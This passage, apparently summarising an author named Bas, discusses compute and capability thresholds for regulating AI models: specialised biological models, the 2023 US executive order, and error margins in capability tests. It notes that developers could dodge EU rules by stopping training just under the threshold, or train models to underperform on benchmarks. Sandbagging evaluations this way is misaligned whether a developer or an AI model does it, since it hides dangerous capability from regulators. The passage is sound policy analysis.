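More reasoning time or better tools can make a model more capable, and so riskier, after training without adding to its training computation. Small specialised models can also be dangerous. Bas gives the example of drug-discovery systems, which need far less computation than a chatbot. A 2023 US executive order tried to allow for such models by setting its reporting threshold at 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousand times lower than for other models.

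The opposite error, a threshold that also covers harmless models, wastes inspectors' effort. If a threshold covers 30 models and only three are dangerous, a regulator who divides inspectors equally among the models will assign 90% of the inspectors to harmless ones.

A developer could also avoid the EU's obligations by stopping training at 9 × 10²⁴ operations and using better data to compensate for the lower compute. Bas notes that developers could even train a model to do badly on particular benchmarks. They could get around a cap on pretraining loss in similar ways.

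Using two measures in sequence reduces these problems. Computation can serve as an easy first filter, because a company knows roughly how much it will use before training starts. Capability tests can then identify the models that need stricter controls. The computation threshold has to be low enough to catch efficient models, and specialised models need a separate threshold.

The capability threshold also needs a margin for error. If a test might understate a model's ability by half, a company worried about a 40% success rate on a dangerous task should act when the measured rate reaches 20%. The company will then sometimes delay a harmless model, so the size of the margin should depend on how the harm from such delays compares with the harm from releasing a dangerous model.
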